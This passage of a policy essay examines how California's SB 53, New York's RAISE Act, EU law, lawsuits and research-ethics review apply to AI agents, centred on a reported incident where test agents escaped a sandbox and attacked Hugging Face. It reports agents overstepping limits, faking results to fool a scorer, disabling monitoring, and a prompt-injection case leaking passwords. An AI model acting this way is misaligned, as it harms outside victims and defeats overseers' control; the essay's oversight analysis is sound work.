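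The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also forbids them to make materially misleading statements about these risks or to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

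All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which has two conditions. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the model's action must be a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law expressly includes theft by false pretences, so a scam run entirely by an agent could qualify.

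Two of the best-known attacks of 2026 each met only one of these conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction, but they injured nobody and there is no sign that they caused a billion dollars in damage. Thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, but people planned and directed that attack.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but face no penalty under this clause if they don't.

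The most useful provision may be the one requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding. A company can still write a vague framework, or weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The European and Californian thresholds both miss small models that are good at persuasion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues made this model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Computation thresholds work better for cyber attacks, where the strongest agents have run on very large models.

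SB 53 is weaker than its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, first wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 itself lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

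In December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that it would also make companies disclose incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The disclosure requirement would matter more for cyber attacks than the lower threshold, because most intrusions don't injure anyone.

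### New York and the federal challenge

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version counted harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The governor and legislature then agreed on changes that brought the act much closer to California's law. New York will have a stricter reporting deadline, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to SB 53.

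Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That November, supporters of a ban tried to put one in the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the ban out of the bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

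An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. By its own terms, the act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress could therefore make Californians less safe by pre-empting SB 53 with a weaker law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than SB 53. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California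 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of deception and carelessness. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint says agents also attacked other outside targets, including foreign government databases that held health information.

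No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

The central dispute will probably be whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Considerable evidence supports this claim. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents leaving each other notes in May and had investigated an alert in June. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April a researcher outside OpenAI challenged an early version of Anthropic's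 Mythos to escape an isolated system, and the model went further than asked and found a way to the wider internet.

OpenAI could argue that agents passing notes and cheating on a test are very different from hundreds of agents attacking another company. A court would have to decide how closely a warning must resemble the harm. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and that standard would help the state. If the state can prove that OpenAI had signs before July of its agents misusing outsiders' systems, those signs would closely resemble the harm.

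Pusateri's point about other labs could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because if the whole industry knows that agents behave this way, OpenAI can hardly call the attack a surprise. But AISI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI did, so those incidents don't prove what OpenAI knew at the time.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI chose to run the tests with its usual filters switched off, though it didn't promote attacks on anyone.

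If California wins on the nuisance claim, developers would have strong reason to guard against whatever their test agents might foreseeably do, even where no AI law covers it. The ruling would be less relevant when customers misuse a public model, because a criminal's own decision would come between the developer and the harm. The parties might settle, which would leave foreseeability undecided, and a trial court's decision would not bind other courts.

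Other states are also investigating OpenAI. In August, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states had jointly demanded transparency from the company (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in his investigation of OpenAI and Sam Altman (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

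### When an agent breaks out of a test

If an agent breaks into another company while its developer is testing its hacking skills, as happened at Hugging Face, the agent cannot be guilty of a crime because the law does not treat it as a person. The main American law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would probably have broken this law and would eventually face an indictment or sanctions. But a foreign state would have intended the break-in, while a developer that carelessly isolated a test would not, so a criminal case against the developer would be hard to win.

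That leaves civil claims. The victim could sue the developer for negligence, and a state could sue, as California has. If another company built the test environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic, each company might blame the other.

It is much less clear what the developer has to report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, says that the state considered the attack on Hugging Face to be below SB 53's threshold. KQED goes further and says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The text does not support such a broad exclusion. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

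- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last has an exception for tests, which is limited to those designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Some agents faked results to fool the automatic scorer, so the incident was arguably reportable if a scorer counts as monitoring and the behaviour showed a higher risk of catastrophe. In that case, since OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, the 15 days to report it would have ended on 4 August.

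Another incident may fit better. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bauer-Kahan's office said publicly that it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold. If legislators cannot tell which incidents meet the threshold, companies will probably interpret it in their own favor.

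European law is also unclear here. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, yet it requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from development. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made generally available two days earlier. On a strict reading, OpenAI might have had to report only the small part of the attack that ran on the released model.

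A company that suffers a data breach may have clearer disclosure duties than the developer whose agent caused it. California requires companies to disclose some data breaches, but KQED points out that no comparable law requires a developer to tell the public that its agents caused one. SB 53's reporting duty does not cover outside testers, because it applies only to companies that train frontier models. If a tester's agent attacked a third party, the model's developer would have to report the incident only if it found out and the incident met the reporting threshold.

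### When someone hires an agent for a romance scam

If a fraudster pays for an agent that courts someone online for a week and persuades them to put their savings into a fake investment, the fraudster is guilty of fraud, just as if a person had typed every message. Anyone who knowingly supplied an agent for this purpose could be guilty of conspiracy or aiding the crime.

In the EU, the scam would also break Article 5, since the agent's deception causes a significant loss. Another article requires providers of systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine. California has banned undisclosed bots in some sales and election messages since 2019. These rules do little more to deter someone who already risks prison, especially someone in a guarded compound in Myanmar. They may have more effect on legitimate companies that build chatbots, since all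 three commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested posed as human when told to.

The developer of the underlying model will usually not be liable if it did not know about the scam. The victim could still argue that the model was a defective product because it lacked reasonable safeguards. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, makes that argument easier by treating software as a product. But the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a victim who lost only their savings would have no claim under it. It does cover injury, damaged property and lost data, and a victim who suffered a recognised psychological illness might have a claim.

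None of the laws requires anyone to report a single scam of this kind. SB 53's definition includes theft by false pretences, but one victim's savings are far below the $1 billion threshold, and many victims' losses might not count as a single incident. The compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied also keep people in charge of the final request for money. That might count as meaningful human oversight, which would put the scam outside this part of the definition, however large the losses.

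There is a larger gap when an AI company finds one customer courting hundreds of people. It can ban the account without warning those people or their banks, and SB 53 and the Code would not normally require it to do more. The banks see the payments but not the conversations, so a duty to share warnings could stop some victims from sending money.

### Whether rules built for people fit agents

In *When AI Agents Attack*, published in July by the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that Europe has enough rules but that they fit agents badly. They write that the EU framework "was built for human operators and static software". Security rules assume that investigators can trace an action to a person or a known service. But one person can now run thousands of agents that look like separate human users, and the agents choose steps that nobody approved. Checks before release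 do little to control what an agent does afterwards.

They add that Europe depends on American models whose safeguards attackers can bypass and whose availability the US government controls. The export order that took Fable 5 offline was still in force when they wrote. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* makes a similar argument about international agreements on cyber conflict, which assume that actions come from human intent. Its example is an electricity grid that may have to cut off a hacked substation within milliseconds, before anyone could approve the decision.

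The contrary view is that existing law is enough. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and negligence and product law already make careless companies pay damages. Rules written for agents may also be out of date within a year. The lawsuits give this view some support. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT under consumer protection, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). However, a suit shows only that the state thinks existing laws apply, and a court may disagree.

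Existing law works best when a person gave the order, as people did in all the reported attacks by criminals and governments. People made the main decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign, although Csernatoni and Pawlak understate the human role when they write that AI did most of it without human guidance. Prosecutors would therefore have someone to charge if they could find the people responsible, which is often the hardest part and was before AI agents too.

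The case for new rules is stronger for attacks that nobody ordered, because there is no criminal intent to punish and victims can sue only if somebody notices the harm. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its own incidents had not noticed the intrusions. Mandatory reporting would fix this problem.

Csernatoni and Pawlak also describe an agent that gathers information about threats for a company. It reads a web page containing hidden instructions and follows them, sending the company's passwords to a stranger. If the instructions had told it to attack another business instead, neither the company nor the model's developer would have intended the attack, and the page's author might be impossible to trace. A court could still consider who had been careless, but it would need to know what the agent had read and done. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals for agents to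 carry verifiable identities and keep logs that others can audit. A legal duty to keep such logs would give courts the evidence they need to apply existing laws.

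## Ethical review of research on agents

Courts can judge carelessness only after an agent has harmed someone. Long before that, researchers publish methods that make agents better at long tasks, and they test agents on real people. Ethics reviewers could stop a dangerous study then, but most reviews focus on protecting the people involved in a study, and few consider how others might misuse the results.

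### Protecting participants

Before a study begins, a research ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, checks that volunteers can give informed consent, that the benefits justify the risks to them, and that researchers will protect their data. Under US rules for federally funded research, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the resulting knowledge as a risk. They can therefore reject a persuasion study because it might distress the volunteers, but not because a fraudster might copy the method.

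Review doesn't always protect participants either. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, a model guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts and adapted its argument to them. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members had not agreed to take part, but the researchers told the models that the users had consented, apparently so the models would not refuse.

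A Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only after it ended, said the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. The researchers decided not to publish their draft, which had reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

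The researchers had a reasonable scientific aim, since people who know that an AI will try to persuade them may be on their guard. But researchers can hide that fact from people who have agreed to take part in a study. Volunteers in the romance-baiting trial knew when they consented that the researchers would not tell them everything in advance. Gressel and colleagues limited the trial to seven days so that volunteers would not become too attached. They screened the volunteers for distress, scanned their messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and had an assistant review the conversations twice a day. A severe alert would have ended the chats and brought in campus counsellors, but no alert of any kind was needed. Such monitoring can still miss quieter harm, and one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

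A committee inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The funds and supplements in the experiments were invented, so participants could not lose savings or fall ill from them. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to complete a quiz to show they understood it.

These protections were weaker in the policy experiments, because the policies were real. Researchers can tell people in a debriefing that a campaign group doesn't exist, but a debriefing may not restore their earlier opinion of farm subsidies. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, part of the effect on political opinions lasted at least a month. Ethics boards could reasonably require a follow-up survey to check whether a debriefing undoes such effects.

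### Protecting bystanders

A study without volunteers may not receive ethical review even if it affects people. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota described sending deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, an open-source operating system, to see whether they would accept it. The university's board decided that this was not research on human subjects. In 2021 a senior Linux maintainer barred the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper. During AISI's tests, the Mythos 5 agent treated a maintainer in a very similar way, though nobody had planned it. A board that reasoned as Minnesota's did would not have reviewed those tests either, because they studied models rather than people.

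The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, addresses this gap. It takes three principles from an earlier American report on medical and psychological research: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. It also asks researchers to consider everyone their work could affect, such as the owner of a computer they probe or a stranger whose data they collect. By this standard, the effects on Linux maintainers and users should have been considered.

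The Menlo Report also tells researchers to plan how they will limit harm if something goes wrong. OpenAI needed such a plan, since it realised that its agents were responsible only a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. But the report is only guidance, and it deals mainly with harm from the research itself, not with what others do with the findings.

### Asking authors about misuse

Machine-learning conferences ask authors to consider how others might use their findings. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to describe their work's broader impact, but it replaced this requirement with a checklist the following year. ICML, another leading conference, requires an impact statement, but its template includes a standard sentence for authors who see no impacts worth highlighting.

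Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) provide a typical example in *Beyond pass@1*, which measured how reliably ten open-weight models completed tasks of different lengths. In their statement, they say that more reliable agents will cause fewer damaging failures, but warn that developers could train models to score well on the new measures without making them more reliable. Under "Dual-use", they note that reliable agents can complete "longer, more consequential tasks with less human oversight", which makes their failures more serious, and recommend appropriate human supervision.

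That paragraph is about accidents and, despite its label, doesn't mention that someone might use a more reliable agent to break into a network or deceive people. A better answer could draw on much of the paper. For example, the paper recommends splitting a long task into short ones and restarting the agent between them, and attackers could follow that advice too. However, the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had already divided their attacks into small jobs, so the advice would give attackers little new.

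Judging the risk also requires checking whether a method works as well as its authors believe. Khanal and colleagues estimate that splitting up very long tasks would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%. But 92.9% is the rate for a single short task. If a job is split into four such tasks and each succeeds independently, the model will complete all four only about 74% of the time, which is below the 79.8% rate without splitting. The method helps only if the agent can notice a failed part and retry it.

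Impact statements take little effort to write and give readers a record they can criticise. But authors usually write them after finishing the work, when they want to publish it. Few experts on agents are also experts on crime, so the statements tend to be general and are unlikely to change anyone's decision.

Gressel and colleagues show that a self-assessment can do more. They withheld their agent's code and instructions, along with the scammers' playbook, but researchers who prove their identity can apply for the code. They published their artificial scam conversations so that others could build better filters. In August 2025 they told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the companies' safeguards did not detect these scams. They present these steps as their own decisions, not as conditions set by their ethics board. Less careful researchers might therefore have published everything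 with the same board's approval.

### Dual-use review in the life sciences

Biologists have a stricter system. A US policy that began in 2012 requires extra review of federally funded studies that could produce "dual-use research of concern", meaning findings that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. It originally covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ more contagious or more resistant to treatment. Reviewers and researchers agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which may change the experiment, tighten security or limit what the researchers publish. The government broadened the policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

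Unlike an impact statement, this system has someone other than the author judge the work, and they can do so before it is done. Early review matters even more for agents than for germs, because nobody can recall code once others have copied it. A case from biology shows the risk of reviewing work late. In December 2011, a federal advisory board asked two teams to leave key details out of papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets, but the teams had already created the viruses. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and journals published both.

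However, the policy is workable because it covers few experiments, and copying them takes a laboratory, dangerous samples and trained staff. Anyone with a computer can copy a planning method for agents, often within hours. A method that keeps an intruder's agent on track will also help an agent that repairs software or organises hospital records, so no short list could separate harmful planning methods from useful ones. A long list would overwhelm reviewers, since one person spending four working days on each of the 1,547 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues would need about 28 years. In addition, companies that do not depend on federal grants do much of the research on agents.

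The biologists' phrase "directly misapply" suggests a reasonable compromise, in which outside review is reserved for work that is ready for misuse, such as a scaffold built to attack networks or a set of conversations for training a model to deceive. A general method for planning or memory becomes dangerous only when someone builds an attack around it, and the burden of reviewing all such methods would far outweigh the harm that review could prevent.

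### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Researchers sometimes withhold findings they consider too dangerous to publish, without any formal review. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

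Anthropic had published similar work when doing so put no one at risk. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company published findings on lattice cryptography, a basis for much of the "post-quantum" encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack would need astronomically powerful quantum computers to threaten today's systems.

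Withholding the December methods was sensible because defenders can protect themselves without knowing them. The NSA told the operators of sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum encryption, which the companies say does not have the same weaknesses. Network operators can make that change without knowing which older algorithm is weak. Developers, however, need the details of an ordinary software flaw to repair it.

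Secrecy makes the discovery harder to check. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys, while experts often have to examine the proof of a subtler improvement. Researchers could demonstrate a complete attack without revealing the method by recovering a key that somebody else had chosen. That may not be possible here, since the companies have reportedly not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power (VandeHei, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026).

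Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that it referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Asking a few independent cryptographers to examine the work in confidence would give the public a better reason to trust it.

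Partial disclosure also caused confusion. The NSA issued its warning on 2 December without saying who had made the discovery. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the companies' role a day later, two days before they confirmed it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings had rattled markets by then. A joint announcement on the first day could have avoided some of this.

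The companies and the government seem to have made these decisions without independent review. Such review matters because a spy agency can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. No public evidence suggests that this incentive influenced the NSA, which urged people to stop relying on the affected systems.

VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to* that the NSA has pushed back on such reports. Goldwasser supports caution about publishing dangerous results but argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is persuasive here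 because two companies separately found weaknesses within months. A short pause might still make sense if a company could not protect its results from theft.

### One paper through each review

These reviews would differ in how they treat ordinary research, such as a paper on better agent memory. Khanal and colleagues found that letting agents keep a simple notebook on long tasks made six of the ten models worse and made no clear difference to the other four. They suggest trying better designs, such as notes that belong to one part of a task or expire after a while.

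Suppose a university team builds such a memory and raises an open-weight model's time horizon on software tasks from two hours to four. Twenty paid programmers rate the agent's notes, and the team plans to publish its code. The table includes the reviews already described and a possible new one, in which testers would measure whether the method makes an agent better at attacks.

| Review | What reviewers would ask | What they could stop | What they would miss |
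|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Did the programmers consent, and are their ratings confidential? | Mistreatment of the programmers | Any use by attackers |
| Menlo Report | Can the agent reach outside systems or store strangers' data? | Unsafe tests, if the university enforces the guidance | Most misuse after publication |
| Impact statement | What harm do the authors foresee? | Very little | Misuse the authors overlook or play down |
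| Dual-use review, as in biology | Is the method on a list, and could someone directly misapply it? | Release of the code, if the list covers it | The whole paper, if the list covers only attack tools |
| Capability test | Does an agent get further on a cyber range with the new memory? | Immediate release of the code | Help with fraud, or with attacks by stronger models |

Only the capability test would produce evidence about attacks. At the prices AISI reported in July, ten attempts at a simulated network with the new memory and ten without it would cost about $24 using DeepSeek V4-Pro, or $920 using GLM-5.2. But twenty attempts would be enough to detect only a large improvement, and the team would also need access to a suitable cyber range and the skill to run an attacking agent safely. Measuring help with fraud would be harder because it would require experiments with people.

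Even a clear improvement would not justify suppressing the paper. AISI estimates that cyber time horizons double roughly every few months, so attackers could expect one more doubling from ordinary progress in about that time. The team could reasonably give the code to security researchers a few weeks early. Keeping it secret for longer would deprive many legitimate users of a better tool, while a competent attacker might rebuild it from the paper.

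### Which reviews would be worth their cost

Reviews triggered by measured capability are most useful where capabilities are highest. A large AI company already has cyber ranges and can test a new scaffold or training method before describing it in public. Requiring such tests of every university team would favour rich institutions and discourage the outside research that checks companies' claims. Funders could instead pay for a shared testing service and reserve it for work that is plausibly close to an attack.

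Staged publication, in which researchers release the least dangerous material first, works well when defenders can use the delay. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. But no software update protects people against agents that are better at planning in general. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019 because it feared misuse. That August, two graduate students published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. A delay is therefore most useful for a specific flaw or attack tool, if the researchers set an end date and say who will use the delay and how.

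The best case for a new requirement is for safety review of dangerous evaluations, such as tests in which agents attack networks with their usual safeguards switched off. Many biology laboratories have a biosafety committee, separate from the ethics board, that checks whether anything could escape from an experiment. A similar committee for agents would ask whether the tasks are solvable, what outside systems the agents could reach, who is monitoring the test, and who has the authority to stop it. These questions are directly relevant to the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and AISI has since adopted several of the precautions they suggest. Staff would also need to tell the committee about warning signs, since OpenAI's staff noticed some in June and let the test continue.

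Such a review would take time, which matters when governments and defenders are waiting for the results. A committee could keep the delay short by approving a test environment once and reviewing it again only when the model, network access or safeguards change. The burden on open science would be small, because few organisations run these tests and the committee would not decide what they publish. The committee should include people from outside the organisation and be able to halt a test.

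Conferences could start by asking that papers on such tests include evidence of a safety review. That would not cover companies that run dangerous tests without publishing them, so governments would have to require review of those tests by law.
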